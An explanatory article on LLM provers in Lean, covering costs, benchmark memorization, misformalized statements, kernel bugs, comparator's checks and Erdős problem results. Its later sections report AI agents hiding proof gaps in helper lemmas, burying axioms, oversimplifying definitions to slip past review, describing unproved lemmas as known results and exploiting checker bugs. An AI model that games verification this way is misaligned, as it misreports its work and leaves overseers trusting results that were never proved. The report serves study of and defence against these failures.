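An LLM prover that works in Lean already uses symbolic methods, because many of the tactics it calls are symbolic procedures. h1's instructions include a worked example in which a proof fails on a lemma name that doesn't exist and the fix is to replace everything with a single call to `omega`. Most proofs need more from the model than that. Here is a short proof that a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4:

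```lean
theorem sq_mod_four (n : Nat) : n * n % 4 = 0 ∨ n * n % 4 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk | hk⟩ : ∃ k, n = 2 * k ∨ n = 2 * k + 1 := ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩
  · have h : n * n = 4 * (k * k) := by rw [hk]; ring
    omega
  · have h : n * n = 4 * (k * k + k) + 1 := by rw [hk]; ring
    omega
```

`omega` can't prove this theorem alone, because it handles only linear arithmetic and `n * n` multiplies a variable by itself. The language model has to come up with the idea of writing n as 2k or 2k + 1 and state what the square equals in each case. `ring` confirms the two identities. `omega` proves that every n has one of the two forms, then works out the remainders, treating `n * n` and `k * k` as unknown whole numbers. If the model wrote a wrong identity, such as (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 3, `ring` would fail on that line and Lean would report the error.

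### What PutnamBench costs now

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, h1 solved 598 of the 672 problems at an average cost of $1.08 per problem attempted, or about $1.21 per problem solved. These costs are estimates, because Moalla and colleagues ran the model on their own machines and priced the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at DeepSeek's public rates.

GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in one run each, at an average cost of $9.17 per problem. Moalla and colleagues then ran eight more attempts at each of the other two, after the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the statement of at least one. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem and only one on the other. These sixteen attempts cost $7,939, more than the $6,162 for the original run on all 672 problems.

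DeepSeek's costs rise in the same way towards the end of the range. h1 solved 467 problems for about $270 in total, or under 60 cents each. Going from 554 to 598 solved problems cost about $260 more, or roughly $6 for each extra problem. The average cost per proof is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

The price has fallen very fast, as the PutnamBench results show:

| System | Date | Solved (of 672) | Cost per problem |
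|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 581 | about $168 |
| Aleph Prover | December 2025 | 637 | $54 |
| Aleph Prover | January 2026 | 668 | $68 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | October 2026 | 598 | $1.08 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 642 | $6.32 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 670 | $9.17 |

The accounting differs between rows. *Beyond the Library* (2026) converted Seed-Prover's budget of ten GPU-days per problem into dollars at April 2026 prices, while Aleph's figures are averages over solved problems only. But the first and fourth rows differ by a factor of about 150 in ten months, which is far too much for accounting to explain. For around 640 solved problems, the price fell by a factor of about eight.

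Better and cheaper models explain part of this fall in cost, and better harnesses explain some of the rest. Another simple loop, Humanfia, also solved 670 problems with GPT-5.5, but at $44.60 per problem, about five times h1's cost. Cost also depends on the pricing plan. *Beyond the Library* reports that its system costs under $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription, but about $29 at the usual metered prices.

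### Harder theorems

PutnamBench no longer distinguishes good provers well. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or above, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. It also solved 78 of 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions. On the same conjectures, the cheap DeepSeek model solved 50, as many as AlphaProof, with a spending limit of around 30 cents per problem.

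The weakest result was on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems that PhD students might meet in a qualifying exam. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol proved 14 of them, at $26.38 per successful proof. This figure excludes the cost of the nine failures, so the cost per proof as defined earlier would be higher. Moalla and colleagues ended some runs because of the expense and others because Lean kept timing out. We can't tell from their experiments what it would cost to prove all 23 theorems, or whether current models could do it at any cost.

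### What drives the cost

A language model has no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again at every turn. Providers cache the processed beginning of the conversation and charge less to reuse it. For GPT-5.5, a million tokens cost $5 as new input, $0.50 as cached input and $30 as output. A cheap harness therefore leaves earlier text unchanged, so that most of the input is cached, and has the model write short edits to limit output.

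Moalla and colleagues ran h1 and AxProverBase with Gemini 3 Flash on the same 100 problems that Requena and colleagues had used, with a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the two systems made a similar number of calls to the model. AxProverBase wrote a whole new proof after each error and averaged about 6 million output tokens per problem. h1 edited its file in place and averaged about 0.6 million, but it read five times as much input, 79% of it cached. At the listed prices, AxProverBase cost about $20 per problem and h1 about $5.

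Caching alone would favour never clearing the context at all, but very long contexts make models worse. Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns between rounds of note-taking in h1, using the same 100 problems and the same model:

| Turns between notes | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 200 | 60 |

With one turn, the model almost never reused cached input, and each solved problem cost about twice as much as with ten. With 200 turns, 86% of the input was cached, but the model solved fewer problems. Without the notes, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 554 PutnamBench problems at an average of $1.96. With them, it reached 554 at $0.69 and went on to solve 598.

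Letting the model think longer before each action was also cheaper. At the low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 problems at an average of $20.63 per problem. At the high setting, it solved 99 at an average of $5.34, because it needed far fewer compilations, although it wrote more per turn. The low setting cost more than four times as much per proof, about $23 compared with $5.40.

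Small flaws in the interface can waste most of a budget. A Lean file begins by importing the parts of Mathlib it needs, and AxProverBase left the model to choose them. When AxProverBase ran Gemini 3 Flash, 42.2% of its failed compilations stopped at an import that doesn't exist. h1 avoids this by loading all of Mathlib in advance. On one 1972 Putnam problem, AxProverBase compiled 287 times, with 175 bad imports and 84 syntax errors, and spent $20 without finding a proof, while h1 solved it for 15 cents.

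Much of the apparent gap between Claude and Gemini models therefore came from a weakness in Gemini that AxProverBase did not cover. Requena and colleagues found that Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models in AxProverBase, where fewer than 1% of the failures with Opus 4.5 were bad imports. In h1, with a $20 limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 problems and Opus 4.5 solved 61.

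Search tools helped h1 more than they helped AxProverBase, which allowed only one round of searching before each complete proof. Without any search or testing tools, h1's score fell from 69 to 49. But removing any single tool lowered it by at most four, so the tools overlap heavily.

The harness also has to check whether the work is finished, because models often stop too early. Moalla and colleagues looked at 30 problems that h1 solved but on which Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, stopped normally without an accepted proof. In 28 of them, Claude Code's final file failed SafeVerify's check because the model had treated a false or unfinished proof as complete, the same fault that referees found in prose proofs. h1 starts another iteration after a rejection, so the fault uses some tokens instead of a referee's time. With Opus 4.8 on FATE-X, Claude Code solved 63 problems, Claude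 Code with h1's tools and prompt solved 73, and h1 solved 83.

### Are the models remembering the answers?

Solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available online, and the models' training data almost certainly includes many of them. A high score on PutnamBench alone therefore doesn't show that a model can prove unfamiliar theorems.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested for one kind of memorization by renaming the definitions, operators and theorems in the Natural Number Game, a popular Lean tutorial that builds up the arithmetic of whole numbers from basic axioms in 68 problems. The new names were increasingly random strings, and at the highest setting the replacement for a name like `add_comm` gave no hint that the theorem was about addition. The logic stayed the same, so renaming should hurt a model that recalls familiar proofs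 by name but not one that works from the definitions.

Li gave each model five tries per theorem at each of six noise levels, with no feedback from Lean. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reason at length before answering, showed no statistically significant loss. All five models took longer on the renamed problems.

This is good evidence that the reasoning models did not depend on the names, but it is limited. The problems are easy, and a model could still recognize the structure of arithmetic under the new names, although Li saw no model do this openly. With only 68 problems, the test could also miss a small drop in accuracy. GPT-5's result was near the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086).

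New problems are a stronger test because a model cannot have memorized their solutions. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on recent contests with models that predate the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam for $565 in total, and Opus 4.5 solved 7 of them for $1,429. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean for about $8 each, without the days of computing that AlphaProof needed. h1 also settled eight statements listed as open in a public collection, including variants of two Erdős problems.

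*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) gives similar evidence for theorems about software. Agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark about Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. They had no existing Lean proofs of these theorems to recall, but they might have picked up some ideas from public proofs for a different verifier. Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, proved the 50 hardest theorems at low effort, and a run that tried a cheaper model first proved every theorem at a third of the original cost.

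These results make it very unlikely that memorization explains most of the success on PutnamBench. Memorization may still account for part of the gap between PutnamBench and the harder sets. Nobody outside the companies can check what the models saw in training.

### Simple loops and designed workflows

Many LLM provers are much more complex than h1. Some plan a proof by splitting the theorem into lemmas, then assign each lemma to a separate agent. Others combine a model that reasons in prose with another that writes Lean. Moalla and colleagues argue that most of this structure is unnecessary with current models. They link their argument to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field.

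The best evidence comes from comparisons that use the same model. Goedel-Architect organizes a proof as a graph of lemmas. Using DeepSeek's V4 models and starting from prose proofs, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems in four attempts each, at $1.47 per problem. h1 solved 598 (89% of the full set) in one attempt each, at $1.08. The Goedel-Architect paper had compared the system with a simple agent built by the same team, which solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset in 32 attempts each. h1 used the same model as that agent, so the paper's comparison made Goedel-Architect's workflow look more necessary than it was.

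The results were similar on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam. Numina-Lean-Agent solved it with a special arrangement of a coordinator and several subagents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 alone, in h1, solved it for $81.52.

Moalla and colleagues found only two problems out of 707 that a designed workflow solved and h1 could not solve with the same model. One is a theorem in group theory from FormalQualBench. MerLean, which breaks a theorem down recursively, proved it with Opus 4.7 in a little over three hours, using a plan with 32 parts. Eleven attempts with h1 and the same model failed, costing $6,000 and taking 255 hours in total. The other is Erdős problem 125. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, proved it in half of its attempts, while all sixteen of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out.

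Moalla and colleagues point out that h1 did prove the group theory theorem once they switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they expect newer models to absorb the strategies that workflows now prescribe. That seems plausible, but MerLean would probably also improve with a newer model. A user who needed that theorem when Opus 4.7 was the best model available would have been much better off with the workflow.

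Some of the other comparisons are closer than the headline suggests. On FormalQualBench, h1 with Opus 4.6 solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 theorems in four runs, so only its best run matched the eight solved by the workflow OpenGauss. Many of the other comparisons use a single run per system, which is enough to show that a simple loop can reach a given score but not that it usually does.

h1 is also simple only in the sense that it doesn't prescribe a proof strategy. People designed its tools, its error handling and its long instructions with great care, and these matter a lot. On six Erdős problems, a single attempt with the full instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. The results support spending human effort on the connection between the model and Lean before spending it on a plan for the proof.

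Workflows may still be faster. Numina-Lean-Agent solved the 2025 Putnam in 3,889 minutes of total working time, compared with 9,636 for h1 with GPT-5.2, although Numina also used other models that may have been faster. h1 does one thing at a time in one file. A proof too long for a model's context needs many files and, to finish in a reasonable time, many agents that share their results. h1 has no way to coordinate those agents.

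## Wrong statements and false proofs that Lean accepted

Every PutnamBench score counts proofs that Lean accepted. An accepted proof can still mislead if the formal statement isn't the theorem people think it is, or if a bug in the checking software lets a bad proof through. Both happened in 2026, and wrong statements were far more common.

### A formal Fermat's Last Theorem that is false

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. On the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. The definition below is essentially Buzzard's, and the last line adds a disproof:

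```lean
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem not_FLT : ¬ FLT := fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Lean compiles the definition because it checks only that the formula is well formed, not whether it is true. The statement is false because `ℕ`, Lean's natural numbers, includes 0. The last line refutes it with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Assuming 0 < a and 0 < b fixes the statement.

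This error does little harm, because a false statement has no proof, and a prover that also looks for disproofs will find one at once. The dangerous errors are those that make a theorem easier to prove than its author intended. For example, if the statement had required positive a and b but had mistakenly covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true, but Fermat himself could prove that case. A reader who saw only the theorem's name would think that Lean had checked the whole result.

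Mishandling zero has also caused an error of this dangerous type. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the benchmark CombiBench about a repeating sequence and its shortest period N. An earlier Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a sequence by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. The assumption could never hold, so any conclusion followed from it.

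### How often formal statements are wrong

Moalla and colleagues found wrong statements by letting h1 attempt disproofs of 236 statements listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of research problems in Lean. Several had short disproofs. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about which spaces are spheres, whose formal version lacked a hypothesis. When a famous conjecture has a disproof of a few lines, it nearly always means that the formal statement is wrong.

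*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the collection's maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations, equal to about 4% of its current 7,559 statements. This count excludes errors that nobody has noticed. Most of the fixed errors were mistakes in translating a clear source into Lean, but some came from the source. For example, Problem 978 on the Erdős list asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is trivially no if one such power divides every value of f, and attempts to formalize the problem led to a rewording that excludes this case.

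Human reviewers who know both Lean and the subject check each contribution. Contributors also add test lemmas for new definitions, and provers such as AlphaProof regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When a prover easily settles an open problem, people look more closely and usually find that the statement was misformalized. This check works well for famous open problems but gives much less protection for routine lemmas, because people expect those to have short proofs.

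Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them Lean could confirm a fault such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The audit counted copies of the same problem separately, so these figures aren't error rates. Correcting the statements raised some provers' scores and lowered others.

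Judging whether a Lean statement is wrong also takes mathematical care. One of their examples of a missing hypothesis is a statement that is true without it. The exercise concerns a linear map on a vector space V and asks for a subspace that meets the map's null space only in 0 and has the same image as V. The Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The condition is unnecessary because the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, implies that every subspace has a complement in any vector space. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise.

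Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives 0. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses the subtraction rule to build a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the open claim that every even number n from 4 up is a sum of two primes p and q. The change has the same effect as replacing p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean's natural numbers the second means only that p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even n from 6 up. Of the 999,998 values of n that Karazoupis tested, 3 and 3 add up to n only for n = 6.

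Program specifications have similar faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit by language-model agents of a benchmark in which a model must write a program and prove that it meets a Lean specification. The agents flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications at least once, 48 of them for hazards specific to Lean. A specification for swapping upper and lower case required each output letter to have the opposite case from the input letter but did not require it to be the same letter, so a program that turned every "a" into "Q" could pass. The paper calls this an uncommon but defensible reading of the task's wording, so it may be hard even for a careful reader to decide whether such a specification is wrong.

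### Lean code attached to research papers

Buzzard counted around 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean-backed theorems, about 13%, where the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the papers' main results, and Buzzard thinks OpenAI published some formalizations before they were finished. Checking only that the code compiles would not reveal these mismatches, and as of November 2026 nobody had systematically compared the Lean statements with the papers for the whole release.

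Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts. Its Lean theorem uses a statement that was already in Formal Conjectures, with only superficial changes, so nobody adjusted the statement to suit the proof. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. Lean has therefore verified the theorem, but not every step in the paper. A model that gets stuck while translating a flawed step can prove the theorem a different way.

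Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. No algorithm can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. The proof doesn't establish how often ordinary papers are mistranslated, which has to be measured by auditing the translations.

### The classification of finite simple groups

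Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the theorem. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but Buzzard estimates that the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. They include most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib lacks. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

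Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. This is a good argument against definitions that are too narrow or garbled, but not against ones that are too broad, since an entry that admitted every simple group would make the theorem trivial. Someone therefore still has to read the definitions. At an assumed 200 lines a day, that would take one expert 28 working days, which is feasible, whereas reading the whole development is not.

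### Agents that hide gaps

These errors can all happen by accident. But an agent that has to finish a proof may also leave out the hard part and conceal the omission. Rammal and colleagues saw this repeatedly when they set thousands of agents to translate 26 textbooks into Lean. According to Rammal and colleagues, some agents weakened hypotheses and others put axioms deep in the code. Others moved a `sorry` into a helper lemma. A minimal version looks like this:

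```lean
theorem helper (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := sorry

theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  helper n
```

The second theorem is the twin prime conjecture, an open problem, yet its own text contains no `sorry`. The gap is obvious in a two-line file, but it could be twenty lemmas away in another file. Lean records which axioms each theorem ultimately depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces, so a program can reliably find such gaps. Rammal and colleagues built a graph of all the dependencies in a project for this purpose.

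Oversimplifying a definition leaves no such trace. Some agents did this to basic objects such as manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension), so every later theorem about manifolds concerned the wrong object. The graph marks suspicious patterns, such as a definition with empty content, and language-model judges look for the rest. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but the agents then hid axioms in subtler ways, so the project needed several layers of checks.

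That project's headline result needs care for the same reason. Agents formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71.3%), but a statement counted as done if its own proof was acceptable, even if that proof used another target whose proof still had a gap. The percentage can therefore include statements that Lean can't trace all the way back to Mathlib.

Training can lead a prover to exploit bugs in the checker without any instruction to cheat, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever proofs the checker accepts. Before version 4.20.0, Lean's search command `apply?` could appear to succeed without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

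### What comparator checks

Comparator is the Lean project's main defence against such proofs. Leonardo de Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes it as a judge that takes two files. De Moura created Lean and is its chief architect. The challenge file contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the solution file contains the untrusted proof. Adamczewski and Bloom explain the attacks that each of its checks prevents:

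| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compile each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer | Lean files can run programs while compiling, and such a program could alter the verdict |
| Compare the proved statement with the trusted one; they must be identical | Proving a similar but easier theorem |
| Compare every definition the statement depends on | Redefining "prime", for example, so that the theorem becomes trivial |
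| Allow only Lean's three standard axioms | Assuming the result, leaving a `sorry`, or using the tactic `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler |
| Run the whole proof through the kernel again | Switching off the kernel during compilation, or inserting theorems that it never saw |

The three axioms are familiar principles. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, and the third is the axiom of choice. `native_decide` adds a further axiom, so comparator rejects proofs that use it. People have already used `native_decide` to exploit compiler bugs and prove false statements.

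After these checks, the user still has to trust the kernel, the sandbox, the challenge file and comparator itself. If the same agents write the definitions and the proofs, as in the textbook project, there is no trusted file until a person reviews the definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, a comparator check would reduce the question to whether those 5,600 lines are right.

The kernel's logical rules are a smaller worry. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translated a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. Anyone who accepts that set theory has good reason to accept the rules. But the kernel is a program that implements the rules, and in July 2026 people found a flaw in it.

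### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows, and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

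The bug was in the code that handles certain complicated definitions of data types. The kernel discarded some parts of such a definition before checking them, so an ill-formed part could get through. Lean's normal front end catches the mistake, so only a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel can exploit the bug. Comparator could not detect the error because it uses the same kernel for its last check. The proof is not evidence about whether the Collatz conjecture is true, since the bug would have allowed a "proof" of the opposite just as easily.

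Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, and Kumar's proof passed the older version. The proof could pass both checkers only if the part that the official kernel skipped was also one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

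More bugs came to light in the same period, mostly through AI. Patrick Hulin had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) states that this bug did not affect comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's models to search for others. The August release fixed another bug, which could get past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more bugs that made it possible to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. Each needs a deliberately constructed input.

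*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes another runtime bug, which made Lean display a meaningless one-page "proof" of the theorem as checked. Ilunga found the bug, which was not in the kernel, while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

Mathematicians who write their own proofs are therefore very unlikely to run into a kernel bug. The risk is greater with machine-written proofs, because a model may search for bugs or learn to exploit them, and models keep getting better at this.

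### Whether more kernels help

In response to the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argued that Lean's kernel does too much (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 30 July 2026). Lean builds general recursive data types into its kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, construct them outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. Paulson also doubted the value of complete proof terms that a second checker can verify, because they use a lot of memory and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

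Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that Selsam had found by then. That is good evidence for independent checkers, though the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof that someone had believed. In the September results, nanoda caught the exploits of one kernel bug but accepted the bad proof that used another. The runtime bug affected only kernels that run on Lean's own runtime. Another kernel, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its code for data types was ported from the official kernel, and copied code gives much less protection than independent code.

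Paulson's criticism of the design seems right, and HOL Light has a formally verified version, Candle. But most AI provers work in Lean, and Mathlib's 2.5 million lines are written in it. For anyone who depends on them, improving the checking is more practical than changing to another proof assistant.

Lean's October release comes with four extra kernels and a command that checks a project with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

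The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which is somewhat circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if it affected that particular proof. A fault in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche run incorrectly. Lean's developers therefore also provide con-ron, a Rust version with a proof that it follows the same algorithm, because the same fault is unlikely to exist in both languages.

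De Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting projects to outside kernels does not scale to the largest ones, such as a Lean proof in information theory with more than 50 million lines. Checking a proof with more kernels also can't reveal that its statement is wrong. Karazoupis submitted the altered Goldbach conjecture to an online version of comparator that runs six kernel checks, and it passed all six. The proof was valid, and only a reader who knew how Lean subtracts could tell that the theorem was not Goldbach's conjecture.

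### Certificates from symbolic provers

Symbolic provers have bugs too. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by the company TBTL, reports a fault in cvc5, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers and other data. Engineers use the split solver to verify zero-knowledge programs, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. A misplaced check for overflow (a number too large for its storage) could make the solver give a wrong answer and so invalidate the verification.

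The usual remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a solver reports that no numbers x and y satisfy all three of these conditions:

2x + 3y ≤ 5, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 2.

If a solver reports that 2x + 3y ≤ 5, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2 cannot all hold, its certificate can consist of the multipliers 2 and 3. The checker multiplies x ≥ 1 by 2 and y ≥ 2 by 3 and adds the results to get 2x + 3y ≥ 8, which contradicts 2x + 3y ≤ 5. The solver may have used thousands of lines of code to find the multipliers, but the checker needs only multiplication and addition. If a bug in the solver produced the multipliers 1 and 1, the sum would be x + y ≥ 3, which does not contradict 2x + 3y ≤ 5, and the checker would reject the certificate.

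If a solver reports that the conditions can be satisfied, the certificate is even simpler, because the values of x and y are enough. For a hard problem, a certificate that no solution exists may be very long, and checking it also takes time and storage.

Lean's symbolic tactics `omega` and `grind` also return proof terms for the kernel to check. Slides by Lean's developers describe `grind` as a tactic modelled on modern solvers that combines several procedures for equations and arithmetic. By contrast, anyone who uses a solver that doesn't produce certificates has to trust all of its code.

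## Open Erdős problems under a fixed budget

Even with a correct statement and a working checker, a prover can miss a proof, or find it on one run and not on the next. Open problems are good for measuring this because a model can't have memorized an answer nobody knew.

AI companies announced many solutions to open problems in 2026, but these are poor evidence of how often the models succeed. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) objects in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely face the same problems, so nobody can tell which is better.

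In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. Liu notes that one, problem 397, had already appeared in the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. Bloom had criticised the use of the Erdős problems website as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for a few, including problem 90, a famous question about how often the distance 1 can occur among n points in the plane. An OpenAI model settled it in May 2026.

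### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection. The system settled nine, or 2.5%.

The system works on proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but have gaps marked with `sorry`. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches. They can send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A cheaper model compares and ranks the sketches, and the system tends to continue from the higher-ranked ones. A search ends when a sketch has no gaps left, or after 3,000 rounds.

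Problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. Gemini conjectured that it does not and divided the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but not the main one, so Gemini split that one further. It looked for powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, and tried to show that the sums leave large gaps at those sizes. AlphaProof then proved the remaining pieces.

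Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine statements and found that they belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four (26, 125, 152 and 846). Bloom's website also lists problem 741 as solved, though the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and a variant of problem 138, but both problems remain open.

When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the failures, they found the kind of concealment that agents had shown in the textbook project. The system often put a problem's whole difficulty into one unproved helper lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when explicitly told not to. In other sketches it left lemmas unproved and described them as known results, but they did not appear in the literature. Because the system had to produce a complete Lean proof, these attempts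 counted as missed proofs rather than false ones.

### What the price of a success leaves out

Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. They acknowledge that this figure omits most of the spending, because they had to run the system on all 353 statements to find the nine it could settle.

The size of the omission follows from a small extension of the formula c/p. Let a successful attempt cost s on average and a failed one f, and let p be the probability of success. For each success there are on average (1 − p)/p failures, so the cost per proof is

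s + f(1 − p)/p.

Suppose that successful attempts cost $40 on average, failed ones run to a limit of $100, and one attempt in five succeeds. Each success then comes with four failures on average, so the cost per proof is $440. Averaging only the successes would give $40. If successes and failures both cost c and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per proof is c/p.

AlphaProof Nexus settled nine statements and failed on 344. The failed searches all ran for the full 3,000 rounds, so each probably cost at least as much as a successful one. If every search cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per settled statement.

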